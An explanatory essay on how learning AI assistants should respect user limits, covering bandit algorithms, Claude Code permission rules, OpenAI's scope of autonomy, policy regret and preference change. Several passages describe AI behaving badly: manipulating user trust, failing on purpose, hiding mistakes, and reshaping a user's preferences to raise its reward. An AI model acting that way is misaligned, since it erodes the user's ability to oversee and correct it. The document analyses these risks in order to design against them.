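The researchers replaced the trees with a planner that weighed the harm from a wrong decision against the burden of interrupting the user and keeping everyone waiting. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, and ask again. Its reward function effectively ruled out delaying a meeting four or more times. Scerri and colleagues say the new version never repeated the earlier failures, and that its occasional mistakes were mostly things like asking a few minutes too early. It monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were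 delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without being told to.

Users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers gave them a tool for writing constraints. Some people forbade Friday to move meetings into their lunch hour. A user who could always answer from the office could restrict Friday to asking whenever they were there at meeting time. Friday could in principle have learned these preferences, but that might have taken a great many interactions, during which it would have lacked information the user already had.

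A constraint in this system requires the probability of a forbidden action to be exactly zero. If the constraints rule out every action in some situation, the planner must avoid that situation and any earlier step that might lead to it. Suppose Ana forbids her assistant to send an invitation without asking, to question her during a board meeting, or to leave a client without a reply for more than an hour. The assistant then has to ask about a client's message before a long board meeting starts, because it would have no permitted option later. If the message arrives after the meeting has begun, the assistant can't follow all three rules, and it's better for Ana to discover that conflict when she writes them.

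The project began as a study of coordination among software agents. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective, lists adjustable autonomy, privacy and office social norms among the issues that the researchers hadn't anticipated. Some users even started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday, their assistant, wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

### Why one "never" can't be one data point

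Suppose Ana accepts 90 of her assistant's bookings and then writes, "Never do this without asking me." If the assistant records her message as one rejection, its counts of acceptances and rejections, which both started at 1, are now 91 and 2. Its estimate of her acceptance rate is 91/93, or about 0.98. That is above the action threshold of 0.82, so the assistant will book the next call without asking.

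She would have to send the same message 19 times to bring the average below the threshold. Even then, Thompson sampling would draw a rate above 0.82 about half the time, and the assistant would book those calls.

Giving the message more weight only delays the problem. If it counts as 50 rejections, the estimate falls to 64 percent and the assistant starts asking. But Ana wants most of the calls, so she usually says yes. After another 142 approvals, the estimate is back above 82 percent.

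The 98 percent may well be accurate, but the assistant shouldn't combine her acceptances and her instruction in one number, because the acceptances are evidence about the calls and the instruction is about who makes the decision. In a competence-aware system, her message would remove levels 2 and 3 from the autonomy profile and leave the feedback profile unchanged.

### Ways to limit what the learner can try

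The simplest limit is to remove the option before the learner chooses, as the constraints in Electric Elves did. No number of approvals can then bring it back. But the option is difficult to define. If Ana's rule covers only calendar invitations, the assistant could still write to a client, "Thursday at 2 works for Ana," which commits her just as much. A rule against all unapproved email would close this gap, but it would also stop the assistant from acknowledging a colleague's message.

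A user-set threshold is more flexible, but it's a poor way to express "never". If Ana raises her threshold to 0.99, the assistant will ask at first, because its estimate is 0.978. After 108 more approvals, the estimate is 199/201, just over 0.99, and the assistant starts booking again. Thresholds suit preferences that are a matter of degree, such as how sure the assistant should be before it books lunch with a colleague.

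Another approach is to use a conservative bandit, a learner that may explore only if it keeps its total reward close to that of a safe baseline. The designer picks a baseline option and a tolerance α, and the learner's total reward must never fall below 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned by that point. The learner therefore has to build up a margin above that limit before it can take a risk.

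For Ana's assistant, the baseline could be asking, which earns 0.8 points per call, with a tolerance of 5 percent. Suppose the worst a booking can earn is −2. After n questions, the assistant has 0.8n points, and it may try one booking only if the worst result would still leave it with enough:

0.8n − 2 ≥ 0.95 × 0.8 × (n + 1)

This holds once n reaches 69. If the worst result were leaking a rival bidder's name, scored at −20, the assistant would have to ask 519 times first.

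This limit guarantees Ana's total but doesn't protect any particular client. The seventieth message may go out without her approval, even if she has said that none should. The limit also depends on the designer knowing how bad the worst result can be. A conservative bandit makes sense for choices Ana has left open, such as how often to suggest a meeting time to colleagues, but it doesn't ensure that a standing instruction is followed.

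Permission can also expire. Ana might let the assistant book one client's calls until the end of the month, up to five calls. If she forgets about this, the assistant goes back to asking. A prohibition shouldn't expire, because her silence would then give the assistant permission she had refused, much as the five-minute limit did in Electric Elves.

### Permission rules in current products

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, but users can set rules that take precedence over it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that an action matching a user's "deny" rule is blocked before it reaches the classifier. An "ask" rule for a specific command always produces a prompt, even if the classifier would have allowed the command. Deny rules also apply in the mode that skips other permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

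An instruction typed into the conversation is less secure. If a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier will block attempts to push code. But the software condenses long conversations to save space, which can remove the message and therefore the limit. An assistant like Ana's should therefore turn her "never" into a stored rule as soon as she writes it, and show her the rule so she can correct it.

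The classifier also has soft and hard prohibitions. A user can lift a soft one by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history with a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. No request can lift a hard one, such as the rule against sending private code or secrets to outsiders. To take an action that a hard prohibition blocks, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

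Anthropic's auto mode can suspend permissions that a user has granted, but its classifier can't approve anything the user has forbidden. By June 2026, 43 percent of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run programs such as Python without asking, which in practice allows almost any command. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would let commands bypass the classifier, so the agent may do less than the user has permitted. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

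When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, people who had already chosen another default kept it. They might see a single prompt offering the change, which they could decline. People who had never chosen a default started in auto mode, with a notice explaining it. Anthropic had evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do, but the company still decided for these users that the agent would have more autonomy, and they had to switch out of auto mode if they disagreed.

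Claude Code also has something close to gated exploration. After auto mode has blocked several actions, it may offer to draft settings that list the servers and storage the classifier should trust. The user reviews the draft and accepts or discards it, and can select "Don't show again" to stop the offers. The classifier ignores such settings if they come from a project's own files, since someone else could have added them. Similarly, a client who writes "Your assistant is welcome to confirm directly" should not be able to give Ana's assistant more autonomy.

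OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls for the user and the assistant to agree on a clear "scope of autonomy" that covers which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm.

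The assistant must stay within this scope even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would help, it should ask for one. Every scope must also have an end time, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates to must follow the same limits. In one of the document's examples, which is close to Ana's case, an assistant can advise a user who is having difficulties with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative to resolve them.

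The *Model Spec* lets a user's history change some behaviour. Its lowest-ranking defaults, called guidelines, can give way to context or past conversations, while user-level defaults change only if someone explicitly overrides them. This division also makes sense for a learning assistant, which could learn from Ana's reactions how formal her invitations should be, but not whether it may send them without her approval.

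These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe no changes to the scope of autonomy in the August 2026 revision, but they mention unspecified small edits that might concern it.

### What strict limits cost

An autonomy profile limits how well a planner can do. Suppose Ana wants 98 of every 100 calls that a client proposes. On the points used above, booking without asking earns 0.98 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.94 per call, while asking earns 0.8. A rule that makes the assistant ask therefore loses her 14 points per hundred calls, the same loss as five unwanted invitations that a question would have prevented. She may accept this loss to keep control, and one leaked name at −20 would outweigh it. But she will notice the interruptions much more than the leaks that the rule prevents.

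Users who tire of strict limits may remove them altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. The *Model Spec* also warns that too narrow a scope can train people to confirm everything.

An assistant can gather some evidence without sending anything or asking more questions. LookOut could mark the moments when it would have acted. Ana's assistant could record the invitations it would have sent and compare them with what she did. After 40 matches, it could show her the record once and offer a month's trial for that kind of message. If she refused, it would not mention the trial again until she did.

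The assistant's record can support a trial for routine meetings, but not for messages where a mistake would be rare but severe. Even if all 40 invitations were right, the true error rate could be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 invitations without a mistake, and even a 1 percent chance of revealing a rival bidder's name to a client is too high. Ana has good reason to keep her rule for messages that could reveal such a name, however well the assistant has done so far.

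## When the agent's actions change how the user responds

Suppose Ana agrees to let the assistant book routine meetings unsupervised for a month, and both will judge the trial by her reactions to the bookings. Her reaction to a booking in the fourth week may depend on how many she has already seen.

If the agent's actions changed how the user responds, that would break the bandit algorithm's assumption that its choices don't affect later rewards. The assumption holds for a stationary user, whose probability of giving each response in a given situation stays the same over time. For such a user, the fortieth booking of a certain kind is worth as much on average as the first. The convergence theorem for levels of autonomy needs the same assumption.

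Ana could violate it in several ways. After a run of good bookings, she may trust the assistant more and check less. She may get so used to its prompts that she stops noticing them, which is called habituation. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. Ana may also get better at spotting bad bookings with practice, or she may lose patience.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a new job, and a bandit can handle that by giving more weight to recent data. Changes caused by the assistant's own choices are harder to handle, because the reactions it collects while trying an option differ from those it will get after adopting it.

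### An option that looks best only when it is rare

Suppose asking always earns 0.6 points. Booking without asking earns 0.9 if the assistant hasn't booked anything in the last ten rounds, and 0.4 otherwise. Perhaps Ana likes it when the assistant occasionally books a meeting without asking, but feels she is losing control of her calendar when it keeps happening. Her tolerance for these bookings changes, while the meetings she wants stay the same.

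An assistant that usually asks, but tries booking every twentieth round, earns 0.9 each time it books. After ten of these trials, booking looks clearly better than asking. If the designer then makes the assistant always book, nearly every later message will earn 0.4.

A learner that keeps updating its averages detects the drop slowly. After ten trials at 0.9, the average for booking doesn't fall below 0.6 until the sixteenth booking at 0.4. The learner then goes back to asking. If it tries booking again after a long enough gap, it earns 0.9 and booking looks best again. The average can't settle on a true value because the value of booking changes with the agent's recent bookings.

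### Comparing with something that can't happen

Ordinary regret gives the wrong answer in this example because it takes Ana's reactions as given. An assistant that always asks earns 60 points over 100 messages. It never has any recent bookings, so booking in any one round would have earned 0.9 points. Ordinary regret adds up that 0.9 over all 100 rounds, which gives 90 points for booking and a regret of 30 for the assistant.

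No assistant could have earned those 90 points, because it would have had to book all 100 meetings while Ana reacted as if it had only ever asked. An assistant that books every time earns 0.9 + 99 × 0.4 = 40.5 points.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this problem and proposed policy regret as a better measure. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t after the options a₁ to aₜ. The two measures differ only in their first term:

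- Ordinary regret: the largest value, over all options a, of Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), minus Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)
- Policy regret: the largest value, over all options a, of Σ rₜ(a, …, a), minus Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Ordinary regret keeps the real history and swaps in a different option for one round at a time. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so it counts how the user would have reacted if the assistant had used that option from the start. (If the learner makes random choices, both measures use expected values.)

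| Over 100 messages | Points earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Always book | 40.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

By ordinary regret, the assistant that always books looks better, although it earns about a third less.

An assistant can even achieve lower ordinary regret by annoying its user. Suppose one kind of message annoys Ana so much that she rejects whatever the assistant does next. An assistant that keeps sending it gets no reward, but no other action would have been rewarded in those rounds either, so its regret stays close to zero. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

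### A user who never forgets

Policy regret measures the right thing, but no bandit algorithm can guarantee that it stays low with every possible user. The proof uses only the first round. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has three options. Any algorithm must pick at least one of them first with a probability of at least a third. Say that option is booking.

A user might never forget how the assistant began. If its first choice was a booking, it earns 0 in every later round, whatever it does; otherwise it earns 1 in each. Over 1,000 messages, the learner loses at least 999/3 = 333 points on average compared with always asking. With twice as many messages, it loses twice as much, so its average loss per message never shrinks.

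More data can't help, because nothing the learner does after the first round makes any difference. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all three options would have earned the same in every round.

An assistant that always begins by asking is safe with this user but fails with one who never forgives being asked. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every user. A designer can still use what is known about people in general. Most people would surely forgive a needless question sooner than an unwanted email to a client, which is a good reason for a new assistant to begin by asking.

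### Holding one option for a batch of rounds

A guarantee is possible if the user's memory is limited, meaning her reaction depends only on the current option and the last m choices (m is 10 in the example). Arora and colleagues have an ordinary bandit algorithm choose once per batch of rounds instead of once per round. The assistant uses the chosen option for the whole batch, then gives the algorithm the average reward as a single result.

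In the example, a batch of 100 bookings averages 40.5/100 = 0.405. A batch of questions averages 0.6, so the bandit's estimate is now higher for asking. Batches of three bookings would have been enough here, since they average 0.57. But if Ana's annoyance appeared only after ten bookings, a batch of three would end too early to capture it. The batch therefore has to be longer than the number of past bookings that affect her response.

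If R(J) is the most ordinary regret that the bandit can have over J rounds, then over T rounds in batches of length τ, its policy regret is at most:

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term arises because the bandit makes only T/τ choices, but each mistake lasts for τ rounds. The second covers up to m rounds at the start of each batch, when Ana is still reacting partly to the previous option. This can distort the result by up to m points. After that, she reacts as she would if the assistant had always used the current option. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

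Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. For a standard bandit, whose ordinary regret grows with the square root of T, the best batch length grows with the cube root of T and policy regret grows with T^(2/3). If the number of messages increases by a factor of 1,000, policy regret increases by a factor of up to 100, compared with about 32 for ordinary regret. Average policy regret per message still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than average ordinary regret.

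The limit on policy regret per message shrinks too slowly to be useful for one person's email. Arora and colleagues apply their method to EXP3, a common algorithm whose ordinary regret with k options is at most √(7Jk log k). Suppose Ana gets 1,250 relevant messages a year, or five per working day. With three options and a memory of ten rounds, no choice of batch length brings the limit below about 1,370 points, which is more than she could possibly lose. Bringing it down to a tenth of a point per message would take about 1.6 million messages. Actual losses are usually much smaller than these worst-case limits.

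The batch's 100 bookings also leave Ana 19.5 points worse off than asking would, and at five messages a day they take four working weeks. An ordinary bandit could back off after a few bad reactions, but this one has to finish the batch unless Ana tells it to stop. If she does, it must stop at once, even though that spoils the measurement.

No batch length helps if the change is permanent. Ana may uninstall the assistant in the second week, or a client who has had three odd invitations may take their business elsewhere. A user or client who never comes back has, in effect, an unlimited memory, so the impossibility theorem applies. Batches can even make such an outcome more likely, because they repeat an option long enough for the harm to build up. Batches are suitable for deciding how often to remind Ana about unanswered mail, but they are a bad way to find out how many unsupervised emails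 her clients will tolerate.

### Better guarantees from stronger assumptions

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves that policy regret can grow only as the square root of T if the other party is more predictable. The proof assumes that the other party reacts to the learner's last few policies by a fixed rule, and that a small change in policy causes only a small change in the reaction. The result covers games in which the learner sees only part of the game's state.

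The learner keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. It follows the best policy for the most optimistic one for a whole period, much like a batch. The maximum length doubles each period, but the learner ends a period early if the data refute the model. An assistant that expected 0.9 points per booking and kept getting 0.4 could therefore end the period long before the hundredth booking. Arora shows that the method needs this early stop and that no algorithm can improve on square-root growth.

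The method also works if the other party's memory fades steadily instead of ending after a fixed number of rounds, which seems more realistic for people. But one of the learner's models has to describe the user correctly, and nobody has such a set of models for how people react to their email assistants.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the user's reaction, which may grow no faster than the square root of T. That would fit a user who remembers everything the agent has done but whose later responses change only slightly because of it.

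### How much users really change

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users.

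Users can give an agent more freedom and also interrupt it more often, because they change how they supervise. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in as it works. A learning system that counted interruptions against the agent would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from them, as it would from fluent users' complaints.

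The figures can't show that using the agent caused these changes, because they compare people at different stages, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always let the agent run freely and 800 never do. If 500 of the 800 stop using the agent and everyone else stays, the share who let it run freely doubles from 20 to 40 percent, although nobody has started giving it more freedom.

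Some selection of this kind is very likely, because users who reached 750 sessions were unusually keen. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, including weekends.

Anthropic mentions other explanations too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. (Anthropic has since changed this default on several plans.) Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may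 have trusted the agent more, or it may just have needed less help.

A better test would vary the agent's behaviour and keep everything else the same. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes such a study. Participants read logs of a simulated week with an agent and rate their trust in it at days 2, 4 and 7. In one log the agent respects the user's stated preferences. In another it keeps making suggestions when the user has told it to go ahead, and in a third it keeps going ahead when the user wanted to approve things first. Every task turns out well in all the logs, so any difference in trust should come from how much initiative the agent took. But participants only read about the agent, so their ratings may differ from those of people who had used it for a week.

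The strongest evidence comes from health research. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk by sending suggestions suited to where they are and what they are doing. In its first trial, 37 inactive adults used it for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a 30 percent chance of sending a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports that the suggestions had less effect on people's activity the longer people had been in the study. The effect also appeared to be smaller when people had recently received many suggestions. Because chance determined when each person received a suggestion, differences in how keen users were can't explain this second pattern.

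### Adding a burden term to the bandit

A designer who knows roughly what the user remembers can give the learner that information. In the example, the assistant could record whether it has booked anything in the last ten rounds and treat this as part of the situation. Booking is then worth 0.9 if it hasn't and 0.4 if it has, and both values are stable. A contextual bandit will learn to book every eleventh time and ask in between, which averages (0.9 + 10 × 0.6) / 11 = 0.627, more than either fixed option. Policy regret does not measure this gain, because it compares the learner only with using a single option throughout.

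This is not enough if a booking also lowers later rewards. Suppose Ana is short with the assistant for ten rounds after each booking, and questions earn only 0.5 during those rounds. The contextual bandit still books every eleventh round, because 0.9 is more than 0.6, but its average falls to (0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 11 = 0.536. Asking every time would average 0.6. Each booking gains 0.3 points immediately but loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 point over the next ten rounds, and the bandit's choice does not account for that loss.

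The second version of HeartSteps deals with this by estimating the later loss and adding it to the bar that a suggestion has to clear. Liao and colleagues measure the burden on the user with a number they call the dosage, X:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95 × Xₜ + 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision, or 0.95 × Xₜ if it hasn't

A suggestion therefore loses half its weight after about 14 decisions, or nearly three days. If the app sent something at every decision, the dosage would approach 20.

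Each night, the app estimates how much future activity it would lose by sending one more suggestion at each level of dosage. This estimate is the delayed effect, η(X). The app then uses Thompson sampling, but sends a suggestion only if the immediate benefit it draws is greater than η(X). If η(X) is zero, the method is an ordinary bandit. In the example with Ana, η would be 1 point, and a booking that gains 0.3 wouldn't qualify. (The app also keeps the probability of sending between 10 and 80 percent, so that it never stops learning.)

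Full reinforcement learning could estimate these later effects without a special term, but it would have to learn how every feature of the current situation affects the next situation. Liao and colleagues assume that a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage, which leaves much less to learn. Learning quickly matters because people give up on an app that takes months to become useful. The assumption is certainly too simple, but when data is limited, a rough estimate of the burden can be better than one from a more precise method.

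In simulations based on the first trial, the new method achieved a higher reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of the 37 participants. The new method also differed from the standard bandit in a way that made it less sensitive to errors in predicting how active people would be without a suggestion, so the improvement can't be attributed to the burden term alone.

Early data from real use showed that the term reacted slowly. One participant responded very well at first, averaging 575 steps in the half hour after each decision time, compared with 344 in the week before the suggestions began. Around 10 July the effect of the suggestions began to fade, but the app didn't start to cut back until about 16 July, and six days of unwelcome prompts could make someone delete an app.

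Asking people how they feel about the prompts might give an earlier warning, but it adds to the burden. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) includes this burden in a later model of HeartSteps, where too many notifications or surveys reduce the user's engagement and so make later suggestions less effective. Ana's assistant would face the same problem if it repeatedly checked whether it was asking too many questions.

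### Planning with a model of trust

A dosage measures only what the agent has done. Some researchers instead try to estimate the user's state of mind. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that keeps a running estimate of how much a person trusts it. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object.

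The robot can't observe a person's trust, so it treats trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and infers it from what has happened so far. To learn how trust changes, the researchers had 222 people watch videos of the robot and rate their trust in it after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. People with less trust stepped in more often, especially for the glass, because breaking it lost 9 points and dropping a bottle lost none.

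A robot that planned without accounting for people's trust went for the glass first, because moving it successfully earned the most points, and people often stopped the robot. The robot that accounted for trust started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online test with 201 people, planning with trust reduced interventions by 54 percent for the can and 31 percent for the glass. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, it reduced interventions by 100 percent for the can and 71 percent for the glass.

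The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary and reducing them was an improvement. An assistant could follow the same plan by booking harmless lunches for a few weeks, so that Ana has stopped checking its work by the time it writes to her clients. If it writes to clients badly, the plan will have made her less likely to override it when she needs to.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that dropped the glass nine times in ten and whose planner accounted for this failure rate. They let the robot fail on purpose, and reduced the reward for moving a bottle so that failing with one would lose few points. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

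The robot had no other way to tell people that it was likely to drop the glass. An email assistant can write, "I often get this client's calls wrong, so please check this one." That is more honest than making mistakes on purpose, and it doesn't harm Ana. But both methods depend on the assistant knowing what it does badly.

The result is also a warning against using trust as a reward. In *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained an adviser for a business game. The adviser could wait for the player to ask, mention that it had a suggestion, make the suggestion, or make the decision itself. It earned up to 20 points per step for the player's estimated trust, 15 for success and 10 for speed.

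In tests with simulated players, an adviser that always waited got the highest trust score, 3.18 out of 5. One that always made the decision itself got the lowest, 2.46, but was the most efficient. The trained adviser came close to the best on both trust and efficiency, with a trust score of 3.10. This worked well partly because the adviser was an expert at the game and deserved trust. If an assistant makes mistakes, rewarding trust would also reward hiding them. It seems safer to use trust only to predict what Ana will do, and not as part of the reward.

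### When the simpler bandit is good enough

Planning ahead isn't always worth the effort. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) compared learners that plan ahead with ones that consider only the next reward. The learners decided when to show a suggestion to someone who is typing, and their reward was the typing time the suggestion saved minus the time it took to look at it.

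Their analysis shows how looking ahead could help. Suppose someone has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". Suppose also that reading a suggestion takes 0.4 for each letter it adds, plus a fixed 0.115, measured in the time it takes to write one letter. Guessing now saves 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) − 0.115 = 0.085 on average, so a one-step learner guesses. A learner that looks ahead waits for the next letter, which will show which word the person wants. Waiting saves 0.485, compared with 0.327 for guessing now and correcting the guess later if necessary.

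Such cases were rare. With the 500 most likely words, the two approaches disagreed in only about 2 percent of situations, even at the reading costs most favourable to looking ahead. In simulations at more realistic costs, the best reinforcement learner scored 9.37 and a simple rule that showed any suggestion with a probability above 30 percent scored 9.27, a difference within the margin of error.

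The researchers then measured how suggestions affected nine people, who typed 42 sentences with and without them. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. People were no less likely to accept a suggestion after they had seen many others. Given these results, the best rule for typing speed was to show a suggestion every time, so a planner could not improve on it. Chitnis and colleagues point out that people don't like constant suggestions, so they must care about more than speed. A study of nine people copying sentences also provides little evidence about fatigue over several months.

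The simpler method also has some theoretical support. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) studies two parties who each learn to serve their own interests, using methods in which the last few moves have little effect on what they do next. In that setting, a learner with low ordinary regret also has low policy regret. If Ana adjusts her habits that gradually, an ordinary bandit will do nearly as well as one that allows for her reactions.

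The right choice depends on how large the later effects are. A booking that gains 0.3 points now is still right if it makes each of the next ten questions worth 0.02 less, because the later loss is only 0.2. If it makes each question worth 0.1 less, the later loss is 1 point and the booking is wrong. An unexpected invitation to a client could easily have later effects that large, but an autocomplete suggestion that Ana can ignore in a twentieth of a second is very unlikely to.

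A designer can check for such effects by comparing Ana's reactions to bookings made soon after another booking with her reactions to isolated ones. In the example, the difference between 0.4 and 0.9 would be obvious. But an assistant that has booked only once a month has no closely spaced bookings to compare. Before making unsupervised booking permanent, the assistant could ask Ana's permission to book a dozen lunches with colleagues in a row, and check whether she is as happy with the last few as with the first.

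## When the agent changes what the user wants

If Ana likes the twelfth unsupervised lunch booking more than the first, she will probably call the trial a success. But the assistant's bookings may have changed what she wants. A user's reactions can also change while what she wants stays the same, as when Ana tires of prompts.

People's goals shift over months even without an assistant's influence, as they grow older and their circumstances change. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on long-term interactions between people and AI systems, points out that this undermines training methods that assume fixed preferences. An assistant that influences the preferences it learns from adds another problem, because it can raise its score by changing what Ana wants instead of serving her better.

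### Four kinds of change

Suppose that after a year Ana lets the assistant book client calls without her approval, which she used to require. At least four changes could explain this, and each can be tested separately.

| What changed | Example | Test case | Result that points to this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her response | She clicks yes without reading | On a quiet morning, have her choose between three times and "no call" for ten clients | She turns down calls that she would have approved with a click |
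| Her belief about the assistant | She thinks it almost never makes mistakes | Show her its true error rate | She wants to approve calls again |
| Her skill | She has forgotten which clients prefer mornings, and scheduling has become hard | Have her arrange calls herself until she is back in practice | Once it is easy again, she wants to keep doing it |
| Her preference | She no longer enjoys arranging calls | Offer her the choice again after the other three tests | She still wants the assistant to book |

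The remedy depends on the kind of change. If Ana has stopped reading the assistant's prompts, it should send fewer. If she trusts it too much, it should show her its mistakes. If her skills have faded, she may want some practice. The assistant faces a choice between serving her old preferences and her new ones only if the preferences themselves have changed.

A learner that receives only ratings can't distinguish the four. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) therefore use "cognitive state" to mean anything that affects how a person judges an action, including her beliefs and emotions. They think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that current methods can separate the two.

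### The scheduling case

Suppose Ana likes arranging her own meetings. On a scale from 0 to 1, she rates being asked at 0.8 and having the assistant book without asking at 0.5. After months of automated booking, she rates being asked at 0.4 and booking without asking at 0.9. The tests in the table show that she is paying attention, knows the error rate and could still arrange meetings herself. Her original preferences favour being asked, but the preferences that automation produced favour booking without asking.

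Meanwhile, Ana's overrides have fallen from 40 in every 100 bookings to 5. Under the second test of respect, this drop is acceptable only if the assistant is doing what the user wants. The answer depends on whether the designer goes by Ana's earlier preferences or her later ones.

To find out whether the assistant improved or Ana changed, the designer could have the assistant show her some of the proposals she cancelled in the first month, without telling her that she had cancelled them. If she still refuses most of them, her standards are the same and the assistant has learned to meet them. If she now accepts them, she has changed. This test wouldn't show whether automation or a new job changed her. The company could investigate that by comparing users whose assistants it had randomly set either to ask before booking or to book without asking. Neither test would show whether the change was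 bad.

### Eight standards for changing preferences

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ, and let the agent's actions affect which state comes next. Each function can score any action at any time, so the one Ana starts with can score what happens in the third year, even if she feels differently by then.

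Which policy is optimal depends on whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding this. To see how they differ, suppose that Ana's preferences switch after six months of full automation, that asking her doesn't change them, and that each month's score is her rating of what the assistant did. Her starting self gives 0.7 to a month in which the assistant does nothing and she arranges everything herself, and her later self gives it 0.2. The table shows which policy is best over three years under each standard.

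| Standard | How it scores each month | Choice for Ana | What it permits or forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | By what she wants that month | Book (30 points against 28.8) | Permits changing her if later ratings repay the early loss |
| Final preferences | By what she wants at the end | Book (32.4 against 28.8) | Permits almost any influence, since earlier objections don't count |
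| Initial preferences | By what she wanted at the start | Ask (28.8 against 18) | Forbids adapting to a later change of mind, even a well-considered one |
| Natural shifts | By what she would have wanted that month without the assistant | Ask | Permits adapting to changes she would have made anyway, but gives no credit for helping her beyond them |
| Constrained current preferences | By what she wants that month | Ask | Forbids any policy that alters how her preferences develop, including for the better |
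| One-step | By what she wants now, ignoring the future | Ask at first, or book if she has already changed | Permits influence that pays at once |
| Privileged preferences | By one set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Permits whatever that set favours |
| Unambiguous improvement | By every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as without the assistant | Ask, or book up to a third of the calls | Forbids anything that leaves one self worse off |

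The first standard's answer depends on how far ahead the assistant looks, even though it seems sensible to let the person living through each month judge it. Over one year, asking earns 9.6 points and booking earns 8.4. Over two years they tie at 19.2, and after that booking scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a change is permanent and the best long-run average after it is higher than the best without it, an agent that looks far enough ahead will bring it about.

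This standard can favour an action that the user likes less both before and after she changes. Suppose automation made Ana rate both actions more generously, so that her rating for asking rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and her rating for booking rose from 0.5 to 0.8. She would prefer asking both before and after the change. But if she stayed generous only when the assistant booked, an assistant that maximised her current ratings would still book, because booking would get 0.8 and asking would get 0.6.

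An assistant that sticks to Ana's initial preferences can still end up influencing her, though this standard seems safer. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one, but he hates it once he is. An assistant loyal to his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway. The standard also depends on which preferences count as initial. If Ana buys a new assistant after her year of automation, her "initial" preferences favour booking, and the new assistant has a reason to preserve that preference.

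The last standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious about harming any one self. It lets Ana's assistant ask, because both selves would rather have it ask than do nothing. If her starting self rated arranging everything herself at 0.85, asking would also fail the standard, and the assistant could only wait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either risks unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

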